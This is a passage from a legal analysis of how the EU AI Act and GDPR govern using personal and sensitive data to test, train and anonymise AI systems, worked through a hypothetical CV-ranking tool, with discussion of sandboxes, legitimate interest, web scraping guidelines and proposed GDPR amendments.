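
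Another option is to guess ethnic origin from names or birthplaces, but such a guess is probably itself special-category data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 GDPR also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Wrong guesses also make the gap harder to detect. Suppose that 70% of the people whom the method assigns to the minority belong to it, as do 2% of the rest. If the errors are random, the measured rates are 25.8% and 29.9%, and the 6-point gap shrinks to about 4 points. To detect that, the developer needs about 1,900 people in each group, more than twice as many as with correct data. The method would also put a sensitive label on tens of thousands of people without asking them.

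A panel of volunteers is the best alternative in many cases. The developer could recruit people from the minority, with their explicit consent, and run their CVs through the tool for a realistic vacancy. It would need 855 people from each group, or 1,710 in all. With 150 in each group, the test would reliably detect only a drop from 30% to about 16.5% or lower. Volunteers may also differ from real applicants, for instance because they polish their CVs less when no job is at stake.

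| Design | Minority members needed | People whose ethnic origin the developer records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants, compare equal groups | 855 | 17,100 | Collects far more than it uses |
| Ask applicants, compare everyone | 422 | 8,440 | Depends on applicants answering |
| Recruited panel | 855 | 1,710 | Volunteers may not resemble applicants |
| Small recruited panel | 150 | 300 | Misses all but very large gaps |
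| Guess from names, compare equal groups | About 1,900 | About 43,000, by guesswork | Wrong guesses hide part of the gap |

Consent is a separate exception under Article 9 GDPR, so a developer doesn't seem to need Article 4a to use sensitive data from a panel of people who consent. But from December 2027, Article 10(1) will require the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1) "whenever such data sets are used". Read broadly, this would extend the six conditions to sensitive data that people gave voluntarily. A developer that pays for a panel would be wise to follow them even if they don't apply.

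Strictly speaking, a developer can't prove that synthetic data would not be enough. To show that a synthetic test misses a bias, the developer would have to compare the result with a test on real sensitive data, which it is not allowed to run until it has justified doing so. Neither the amending regulation nor the Joint Opinion sets a standard of proof. The word "effectively" in condition (a) helps the developer a little, because an alternative that works only in theory doesn't count.

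The developer can try the less intrusive tests in order and record what each one found and what it could not have detected. If the ordinary comparison and the synthetic pairs reveal problems, the developer fixes them. If a panel then still shows a gap, the developer has evidence that the earlier tests missed something. If the panel is too small to show anything, the developer can use the sample-size calculation to explain why it needs more data. An authority that demanded more certainty than this would in effect remove the permission.

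### Who are the "other parties"?

Condition (d) bars "other parties" from receiving or accessing the data, but the AI Act doesn't define that term. The GDPR defines a similar term, "third party", which excludes the controller's own processors. If the two terms mean the same thing, the developer may store data on its applicants' ethnicity with a cloud company that acts as its processor. If "other parties" means everyone except the developer, the developer has to keep the data on its own servers.

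The wording somewhat favours the strict reading. The AI Act uses "third party" elsewhere, for example in Article 25(4), so Parliament and Council could have used it in Article 4a. Article 59 expressly lets participants share the data they originally collected, in accordance with data protection law, but Article 4a contains no such clause. The EDPB and EDPS also insist that exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data must be narrow.

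On the other hand, condition (c) already limits access to authorised persons, and the staff of a processor can be authorised. Most small companies rent their computing power, so the strict reading would reserve the permission largely for firms with their own data centres, although one aim of the 2026 amending regulation was to help smaller companies. For ordinary hosting, the lenient reading seems better to me, but no company can be sure that it is correct. The wording is the same in the Commission's proposal and the final law, and the Joint Opinion does not discuss it. A cautious developer would encrypt the data before uploading them and keep the key, or process them in an enclave, so that the host can't read them.

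Even the lenient reading probably doesn't let outside auditors see the data. An independent auditor decides for itself what to examine, which probably makes it a controller rather than a processor, and so a third party under the GDPR. The auditor could instead write the test program, have the developer run it on the protected database and receive only the totals. It would then need another way to check that the developer hadn't altered the records. Parliament and Council can hardly have meant condition (d) to block official inspections by supervisory authorities.

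Condition (d) causes the most trouble when several companies together hold enough data for a test that none of them could run alone. Ten employers, each with about 850 applicants including about 42 from the minority, would together have the 8,440 applicants the test requires. But if nine of them sent their applicants' ethnic origin to the tenth, they would breach the condition on either reading.

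They can avoid this if each employer does its own counting. For every vacancy, the employer works out how many minority applicants the tool would have shortlisted if ethnic origin made no difference. If 5 of 100 applicants are from the minority and the tool shortlists 30 people, the expected number is 1.5. The employer then totals the expected and actual numbers across all its vacancies and passes on only those totals, plus a measure of how much they vary by chance. Secure aggregation can hide each employer's totals from the others. No record of anyone's ethnic origin leaves the employer that collected it, so this should satisfy even the strict reading. Counting by vacancy also prevents a false alarm when minority applicants happen to apply for the most competitive jobs.

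Secure multi-party computation is useful when two companies hold different facts about the same people, for example when the developer has the scores and the employer has the ethnic origins. Each would send the other random shares of its numbers, and the two would jointly compute the selection rates. On a literal reading, the employer has "transmitted" the data. Yet each share is meaningless on its own, and neither company gains access to personal data it didn't already have. If the purpose of condition (d) is to keep sensitive facts from spreading, this method serves that purpose better than most cloud contracts do. The joint guidelines that the EDPB and the Commission are writing would be the obvious place to confirm this.

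### Article 59: old data in a sandbox

Article 59 deals with a different obstacle, the GDPR's purpose limitation principle. Suppose a company wants to train a lung cancer detection system on chest scans that a hospital collected to treat patients. Article 6(4) GDPR allows reuse for an incompatible purpose if the person consents or if EU or national law permits it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140* page, the AI Act is such a law for sandbox projects, and it also meets the requirement in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR for sensitive data such as scans.

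The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 59* page limits this to systems that safeguard a substantial public interest in at least one of five fields:

- public safety and public health, including the detection and treatment of disease;
- protection of the environment, biodiversity and the climate;
- energy sustainability;
- safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks;
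- efficiency and quality of public administration and public services.

A private company may run the project, so the cancer detector qualifies even if its developer is for-profit. The ranking tool almost certainly doesn't qualify. If its developer adapted it for hiring nurses in public hospitals, the developer could cite the last field, but would still have to explain how a faster shortlist safeguards a substantial public interest.

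As under Article 4a, the permission applies only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The data must also be necessary for meeting one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as representative training data, so the permission is of little use for other systems, however beneficial they are.

The isolated environment that Article 59 requires must be under the prospective provider's control. Participants may share the original data outside it only as data protection law allows, and they may not share personal data created in the sandbox. If the cancer project produced a file rating each patient's risk, that file would have to stay inside. Participants must also watch for high risks to the people concerned and be able to stop the processing.

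Under Article 59(1)(f), the processing must not lead to measures or decisions affecting the people whose data it uses, or limit their data protection rights. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), calls this condition particularly challenging. If the system finds a tumour in an old scan that the hospital's doctors had missed, calling the patient back would be a measure affecting that patient, so a literal reading forbids it. That result seems absurd, and the hospital's duty of care would presumably prevail, but the article makes no exception for decisions that help people. The project plan should cover such cases, and the authorities should agree to it before training starts.

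The sensible reading of the condition is that nobody may use a person's sandbox data to decide something about that person. The condition also can't mean that the finished product may never affect a former patient, because any successful cancer detector will eventually examine some of the people whose scans trained it.

Participants must delete the personal data when their participation ends, or earlier if the retention period runs out. They must also keep logs of the processing while they participate, but not afterwards unless other law requires it. If someone complains a year later, the most detailed evidence may therefore be gone. The technical documentation, which must describe how and why the participants trained and tested the system, will remain, along with a short summary on the authority's website. The deletion rule also applies to the trained model if it counts as personal data,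 which depends on whether it is anonymous. A later section covers that question.

Article 59 doesn't override stricter law. If national law allows the use of certain health records only for purposes it names, that limit still applies in the sandbox. Police projects must meet the same Article 59 conditions as other projects and also be based on a specific EU or national law.

### Who supervises the sandboxes, and when do they open?

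Article 59 has applied since August 2026, but a company can use it only where a sandbox exists. The 2026 amending regulation moved the deadline for Member States to set one up from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Under Article 57(1), several countries may run a sandbox jointly. A company in a country without a sandbox may therefore have to wait up to a year to use Article 59.

The authorities that run the sandboxes are often not data protection authorities, so Article 57(10) requires them to involve the competent data protection authorities in running the sandbox and supervising the processing of personal data there. The EDPB and EDPS point out that a data protection authority can't fine participants under the GDPR if it has supervised their project and given guidance on compliance. They say this significantly limits the authorities' powers, which is why they wanted the law to make clear which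 authority is responsible.

Their main worry was the new EU-level sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may set up, for instance for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission planned it for 2028 and included no provision on data protection authorities. The final Article 57(3a) largely fixes this by transferring the duties of national authorities to the AI Office where relevant. These should include the duty to involve data protection authorities, and the Commission must set out the details in an implementing act. The EDPB did not get the formal advisory role it had asked for.

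### Testing on real applicants

Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, outside any sandbox, before putting them on the market, but it does not itself permit the use of personal data. WilmerHale notes that it includes systems for employment. Since July 2026 it has also covered AI in many of the products regulated by Annex I. The provider needs a testing plan and may work with a future deployer, so the developer could test its ranking tool with one of its client firms.

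Participants must first give informed consent under Article 61. They need to know the purpose and duration of the test, that they may refuse or leave at any time without disadvantage, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. They can also have their personal data deleted. The police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people it involves.

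This consent to take part in a test is legally separate from consent to the processing of personal data, so the developer and the employer still need a legal ground under the GDPR for every CV, and an exception under Article 9 for any sensitive data. Accordingly, Article 2(7) does not mention Article 60.

Job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, in which case their consent isn't free. The employer can reduce the pressure by having its recruiters make their shortlist as usual, without seeing the tool's ranking or knowing who agreed to the test. The developer then compares the shortlist with the ranking. The developer could also use the consent form to ask participants for separate, explicit consent to record their ethnic origin. That would give it a panel of real applicants, although a single employer's test will rarely attract the thousands that the calculation above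 requires.

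## On what legal ground can a model be trained on personal data?

The AI Act allows a company to train a model on personal data only for bias correction (Article 4a) and in a few sandbox projects (Article 59). The developer of the ranking tool therefore needs a legal ground in Article 6 GDPR to train on old applications.

Four of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR do not apply. The developer has no contract with the applicants, no law requires it to build a ranking tool, it performs no public task, and nobody's life depends on the tool. Consent is possible in theory, but the client firms would have to get it from people who applied years ago, and anyone could withdraw it later, when the developer has no easy way to remove their data from a trained model. That leaves legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f), on which private AI developers often rely.

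The client firms also need a legal ground for handing over the applications. They collected the applications to fill vacancies, so under Article 6(4) GDPR they must also show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The factors include the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the consequences for the applicants, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Training a commercial product for other employers is very different from filling a vacancy, so compatibility may be the weakest point in the arrangement.

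### The three-part test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) explains how legitimate interest applies to AI models. A company relying on this ground must pass all three parts of the test and document its reasoning.

The first part requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. A tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would probably pass as well. Collecting CVs that might be useful for a future product would not, because that interest is speculative.

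Next, the processing must be necessary. It must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive method that is reasonably available and equally effective. If a model that needs no personal data would work as well, the processing fails this test. The EDPB also tells authorities to look closely at the amount of data. The developer's experiment with 100,000 and 200,000 applications is useful evidence on this point because it shows which extra CVs improved the model.

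The third part, the balancing test, weighs the interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned. In the Opinion, the EDPB asks authorities to consider the people in the training data separately from those on whom the model is later used. With the ranking tool, a new applicant may lose an interview, and the EDPB names the pre-selection of job applications as a possible threat to the right to engage in work. A past applicant whose CV is in the training data can no longer lose the job, but has lost control of the CV and could suffer if the model reveals its contents.

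Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who sent a CV to a logistics firm in 2021 could hardly expect a software company to train on it. The EDPB does not accept that information alone creates an expectation, so a line in the firm's privacy policy would not be enough. In its 2023 Meta ruling, the Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and what users could expect.

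### Measures that can tip the balance

A company that would lose the balancing test can add safeguards and weigh again. The EDPB's examples for the development stage include:

- a waiting period between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to object;
- an opt-out that requires no reasons, whereas Article 21 GDPR covers only objections based on a person's particular situation and lets a controller with compelling grounds refuse;
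- erasure on request even where Article 17 GDPR would not require it;
- invented names and email addresses in place of the real ones;
- a way to report that the model has reproduced someone's data;
- public information beyond the legal minimum, such as details of every dataset.

Differential privacy and similar training methods can count too, even if they don't make the model anonymous.

A measure counts as an extra safeguard only if the GDPR doesn't already require it. Data minimisation probably already requires developers to drop photographs and replace email addresses with codes, so these steps count for little in the balancing test. It is also unclear exactly what the GDPR already requires, since Article 25 calls for "appropriate" measures and almost any good measure might be appropriate. The EDPB leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

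For the ranking tool, the balance therefore depends mostly on notice and choice. The client firms have their applicants' email addresses, so they could write to everyone who applied in the last three years, explain the plan, allow six weeks for a one-click opt-out, and leave anyone whose message bounced out of the training data. These steps would give the developer a defensible case, whereas pseudonymisation alone, however good, would probably not be enough to pass the balancing test.

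### The German rulings on Meta

A German court applied the test five months after the Opinion. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users in the EU. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025.

After a provisional examination, the court accepted Meta's interest as legitimate and saw no equally effective alternative. In weighing that interest against users' rights, it noted that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as full names and phone numbers, and that users had received notice and could object or make their posts private. These are largely the kinds of safeguard the Opinion describes.

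The reasoning is weakest on people who appear in someone else's posts. The court held that the ban on processing their sensitive data takes effect only when they ask for its removal. But a person without an account, whose illness a friend mentions in a public post, gets no notice from Meta and may never learn there is anything to remove.

In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was no longer urgent enough for interim relief, and did not decide whether the training was lawful. Since both cases were interim proceedings, neither settles the question. The Cologne ruling would also be of limited use to the ranking tool's developer, because job applications were never public and applicants had no privacy setting to change.

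### What happens to a model that was trained unlawfully?

If a company fails the test, the data protection authority can fine it, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. Retraining the model without the unlawful data may be enough to avoid this.

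The effect of unlawful training on later use of the model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data, a question covered in the next section. If it does, and the same company uses it, an order to erase the training data would in principle stop the later use of those data too. Even without an order, the company must take the earlier breach into account when it claims a legitimate interest in using the model.

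A company that uses another company's model must do its own checks. An employer that installs the ranking tool on its own machines should ask where the applications came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The EDPB expects more detailed checks where the risks are higher. From December 2027, the developer will have to sign an EU declaration of conformity stating that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account, but it doesn't prove compliance.

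If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its operation. When an employer then feeds in new CVs, the GDPR applies only to the processing of those CVs.

Even if a company anonymises a model after training it unlawfully, the authority can still penalise the original training, and the corrective powers the Opinion refers to include erasing the model. The company also has to prove that the model is anonymous. National law may add further limits. For example, the Opinion mentions an Italian rule that forbids any use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

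### Data scraped from the web

The Opinion deals only briefly with web scraping, which supplies much of the text and images for generative AI. The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026, focus on the subject. They cover private organisations that scrape data for generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. They would cover our developer if, for example, it fine-tuned a language model on career profiles from public websites.

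Before collecting anything, the controller should:

1. consider synthetic data instead of personal data;
2. define precise criteria, such as pages in one language about one topic, because a crawler that follows every link soon collects things that nobody planned for;
3. map the data and make an inventory;
4. filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank transactions or location data;
5. exclude kinds of websites that typically contain such data, such as social networks used mainly by minors;
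6. exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

During and after collection, the controller should:

1. remove personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers;
2. replace some or all real data with synthetic data, where feasible;
3. anonymise the rest where feasible, or else pseudonymise them, for instance by putting placeholders where names were.

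The format filter works for phone numbers but would miss a post about a nurse from Graz who became a forester. Synthetic text doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it usually comes from a language model that was trained on scraped pages.

According to the draft, consent is an unlikely ground because a scraper has no contact with the people concerned, and the absence of a robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent. For legitimate interest, the draft gives as examples that users can expect scraping on an open platform that tells them about it, but not on one that forbids scraping and blocks it technically.

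One mitigating measure in the draft is to exclude pages behind a login and data that people don't realise are accessible, such as timestamps that a social network may send to a scraper but not show to ordinary visitors. In the draft's worked examples, a company that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without protecting against misuse cannot rely on legitimate interest. The developer of a text model generally can if it uses only content that people have clearly made public, limits memorisation, respects copyright objections, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

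The controller must also tell people what it is doing with their data. Where individual notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, a public notice can replace it. Under the draft, a public notice is enough for twenty years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers, but not for a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses the company has. Our developer is nearer to the second case, because its client firms can contact the applicants.

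Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that the draft turns robots.txt, a simple, 30-year-old technical standard, into a legal barrier, which would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services, but the objection has some force. The website's owner writes the file, not the people whose data are on the site. A large platform could use it to keep competitors out while training on its own users' posts, a practice these guidelines don't cover. The file is still relevant as evidence of what users expect, if they know about it. Listing it as a data minimisation measure is harder to defend, because a site's refusal to allow scraping is weak evidence of whether the data are necessary.

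### Sensitive data collected by accident

Anyone who scrapes the web at scale will pick up posts about illnesses, religion or sexual orientation. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions to the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing such data neatly fits model development. Read strictly, the ban could make most web-scale training unlawful.

The draft looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines. The Court of Justice held there that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore doesn't have to check every page on the web in advance, but must act when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB would apply this reasoning to AI training if four conditions hold:

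- the processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways;
- the sensitive data are incidental and residual, and the controller did not intend to collect them;
- the controller can hardly tell in advance whether and how far it will collect them;
- the controller takes measures to prevent their dissemination.

To meet the last condition, the controller must filter before collection and delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them or someone plausibly points them out. It must test the model against privacy attacks, filter its outputs and keep monitoring them. Over time it should also consider "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. These requirements go further than those of the Cologne court, which relied on requests from the people affected.

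The first condition is the most doubtful. A search engine links to a page that someone else published and can remove the link within minutes, whereas a model absorbs the content. The draft itself says that personal data can't easily be deleted from a trained model. The EDPB seems aware of the problem, since it limits the reasoning to similar activities and says that it creates no general exemption.

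This argument almost certainly doesn't work for the ranking tool. A company that gets job applications from a few client firms is not like a search engine, and it knows that some applications will mention a disability or a mosque. The firms would have to remove such details before sharing the applications.

### What came of the consultation

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026. By 17 November, the EDPB had published neither a final text nor a report on the responses, so the guidelines remain a draft. An earlier consultation, on guidelines about the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), closed on 31 October 2025, and the EDPB (2026) report on its 33 contributions is dated September 2026. At that pace, the outcome of the scraping consultation would come in autumn 2027.

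The known responses to the draft disagree. Zyte finds it too strict, while EPIC, a US privacy organisation, wants the EDPB to say more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which it believes is nearly always. EPIC also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers, who scrape without a particular use in mind and sell the results to many buyers.

This second point identifies a real gap, because the steps before collection help only if the collector follows them, and a company that buys a finished dataset can't go back and exclude websites. The GDPR applies to brokers even without the guidelines, and the buyer remains responsible for its own processing. EPIC's broader claim that scraping is nearly always unlawful goes further than the GDPR, which has no such rule and leaves the answer to the three-part test.

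### What the AI Act adds for general-purpose models

The AI Act does not decide whether a provider may train on personal data, but Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The Commission's AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers the types and approximate amount of data, the main public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish.

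For scraped content, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains by volume of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A person could learn from this list that a big forum is in the training data, but probably not that a village sports club's website is. Under the EDPB draft, the privacy notice should go further, listing sources as fully as possible, describing the kinds of sources left out and explaining why. A provider that publishes only the AI Act summary may therefore not meet the GDPR's requirements.

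The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps providers show that they comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with little on personal data. Providers use the documentation form to describe any methods for detecting unsuitable data sources, such as unlawfully processed personal data, but they don't have to publish the form. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to respecting robots.txt, which is also part of the EDPB's advice on personal data.

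The Act bans one form of scraping. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban clearly targets businesses like Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-search service from billions of online photographs. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR in 2024. According to the Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, the ban does not cover scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because such a model doesn't recognise anyone. A company that scrapes faces for this purpose still needs a legal ground under the GDPR.

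### The proposed GDPR amendments

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI unless the person's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. Companies would have to minimise data, protect any data the model retains, be more open about the processing, and give people an unconditional right to object.

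A second change would add an exception to Article 9 for leftover sensitive data. The controller would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This resembles the EDPB's approach, but without the comparison to search engines. The exception could help the ranking tool's developer if it overlooked a stray mention of an illness.

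The member states in the Council changed their position on Article 88c. A Council draft explicitly rejected it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The June draft still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform critique which objects that much of the substance had moved into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance. By September the idea had returned as Article 88bis, which is part of the negotiating position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position also includes new safeguards for sensitive data in AI training.

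| | GDPR today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible under the general test | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Only for reasons relating to the person's situation | Unconditional | Reference to the existing right |
| Leftover sensitive data | No exception | New exception: avoid, remove or shield | Allowed for AI training, with new safeguards |
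| Legal status | In force | Not law | Not law |

Supporters expect lower costs and more certainty. The Irish government, which chairs the Council's negotiations, says the package will cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that providers already rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the new article would settle legal disputes over the practice. However, it would settle only part of the problem. The EDPB has accepted since 2024 that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies mostly struggle with necessity and the balancing test, and allowing them to rely on legitimate interest doesn't clarify how to meet either requirement.

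noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation of Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in anything they did in the context of AI, even with decades-old data about people who were never their customers. This probably overstates the effect. Both Cornelißen and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describe Article 6 as the continuing legal basis, and Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test.

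EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, makes a more cautious version of the objection in *The Digital Omnibus*. It warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. This risk seems realistic because courts may assume that a new article was meant to change something.

noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the Council's text refers to Articles 21 and 24 GDPR, which apply anyway. If those are the only safeguards on legitimate interest, people would get less than under the Commission's proposal, which offered an unconditional opt-out. For the developer's past applicants, the difference is between clicking a link and having to explain why their situation justifies an objection.

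noyb also expects the change to benefit large US companies most, since few European firms have as much data or capital. That is plausible for general-purpose models. A small developer of a specialised tool might still gain, because legal uncertainty weighs more on a company without a large legal department. The Council itself seems unsure about smaller firms. According to Rudl, it wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for them.

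In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the teachers' union body ETUCE urged governments to reject the September text because it would let large technology companies exploit students' and educators' data. Under Article 6 GDPR, public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a state school couldn't rely on the new article to train a model as part of its teaching. A learning platform company could try to rely on it if it decided to train on pupils' data for its own purposes. The balancing test gives children's interests particular weight, but the unions' concern is reasonable if that test becomes a formality.

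Latvia raised a different problem in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March. It argued that an exception for AI alone undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. The exception for leftover sensitive data would cover our developer if it trained a model on old applications, but might not if it had people read the same applications and write fixed scoring rules, although the applicants' privacy would be at similar risk. Supporters could reply that only model training involves too much data for anyone to check it all. That is a good reason for an exception based on scale, but a weaker one for an exception based on the technology.

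Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October 2026. A developer that trains a model this winter must pass the three-part test as it stands, and can't count on a later amendment to supply a legal ground that was missing at the time.

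## When is a dataset or a trained model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer can train on an anonymous dataset without a legal ground, keep it indefinitely and sell it. For a trained model, anonymity determines whether unlawful training affects later use, and whether a company that leaves a regulatory sandbox must delete the model along with the data.

Anonymity also matters under the AI Act, because Articles 4a and 59 apply only if anonymised data would not be enough. A company may therefore argue both that its training set is anonymous, so that the GDPR does not apply, and that anonymised data are too crude for its bias test, so that it can use Article 4a. Both claims can be true, but they are in tension because the details that make a CV useful also make it recognisable.

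### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under recital 26 GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, divide the test into whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data are anonymous.

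A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a given context so that somebody could treat them differently. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog, so that description identifies them.

The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero. The Court of Justice treats it as insignificant where the law prohibits identification, or where identification would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. In its draft, the EDPB interprets both exceptions cautiously.

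The EDPB assumes that people generally obey legal prohibitions, but evidence can rebut this assumption, for example if nobody enforces the prohibition or others have already broken it. In its example, a media company wants to share data with a local authority. The authority will not hack the company's servers to identify people, so the data are anonymous for the authority. Criminals abroad might intercept the data and also break into the company's outdated servers, so the data are not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security and test again. A contract that forbids identification counts for less than a law, because the parties can change or ignore it.

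A company can't claim that a dataset or model is anonymous because it lacks the skill to identify people if it could easily hire someone who has that skill. It also shouldn't rely much on having no motive to identify them, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. The EDPB also considers that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from running the known identification techniques, and it expects AI agents to lower the cost further. Finding the additional information that a technique needs may still be hard.

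If the client firms gave the developer of the ranking tool coded CVs under a contract that forbade it to look anyone up, the CVs would therefore still be personal data. Anyone at the developer could match the nurse who became a forester to a public career profile in a few minutes.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Until 2025 it was unclear whether coded data are personal for a recipient that has no access to the key. The Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. To decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, it invited them to comment.

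The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, which had carried out the valuation that people were commenting on. Only the SRB could connect a code to a name. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and after five complaints the EDPS reprimanded the SRB for not telling people that their data might go to the firm. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

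The Court of Justice decided three points:

- A personal opinion relates to its author by its nature, so the EDPS didn't have to examine the purpose or effects of the comments to show that they concerned the people who wrote them.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. For Deloitte, the comments may have been anonymous, on two conditions. Deloitte must have been unable to undo the SRB's safeguards, and it must also have been unable to identify the authors in other ways, such as cross-checking the comments against other information.
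- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects them. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have named Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't do.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for the General Court to rule on a remaining plea. It didn't decide whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone. The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to the EU's own institutions, but courts interpret its definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

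The second point helps recipients, but the Court limited it. If a controller passes impersonal data to someone with reasonable means of identifying the people, the data are personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the controller. A company therefore can't make data anonymous just by sending them through an intermediary that can't identify the people.

The ruling matters for AI because developers often train on data that someone else collected and pseudonymised. The law firm blog Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that a developer in this position would need to assess its own means of identifying people. The ruling helps the client firms much less because they hold the names. They remain controllers of personal data and must tell applicants that the developer will receive their CVs, even if it could never identify anyone.

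The ruling also leaves it unclear for whom the "anonymised data" in Article 4a must be anonymous. Suppose an employer gave the developer a table of scores and ethnic groups, without codes, that the developer could not link to anyone. Under the relative approach, the table would be anonymous for the developer, which would then not need sensitive data of its own. But the employer would still have had to ask applicants about their ethnic origin, so it would itself need to rely on Article 4a or explicit consent.

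### The guidelines on pseudonymisation

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the guidelines treat pseudonymised data as personal if additional information could link the data to an individual. After the ruling, this is still correct for the controller with the key and for anyone who could reasonably get the key or identify people without it, but it is too broad for everyone else.

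The EDPB was still working on a final text in February 2026, after a stakeholder event described in Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Participants disagreed, particularly about online advertising. Some asked the EDPB to reconsider whether singling someone out is enough to identify them, while others insisted that any identifier that lets a company target a person is personal data. *A critical assessment of the EDPB 01/2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation*, a report held by the University of Southampton, finds that inconsistencies make the January draft hard to follow for readers who want a consistent approach to identifiability. Where the draft and the judgment differ, a company should follow the judgment.

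### What the draft on anonymisation would change

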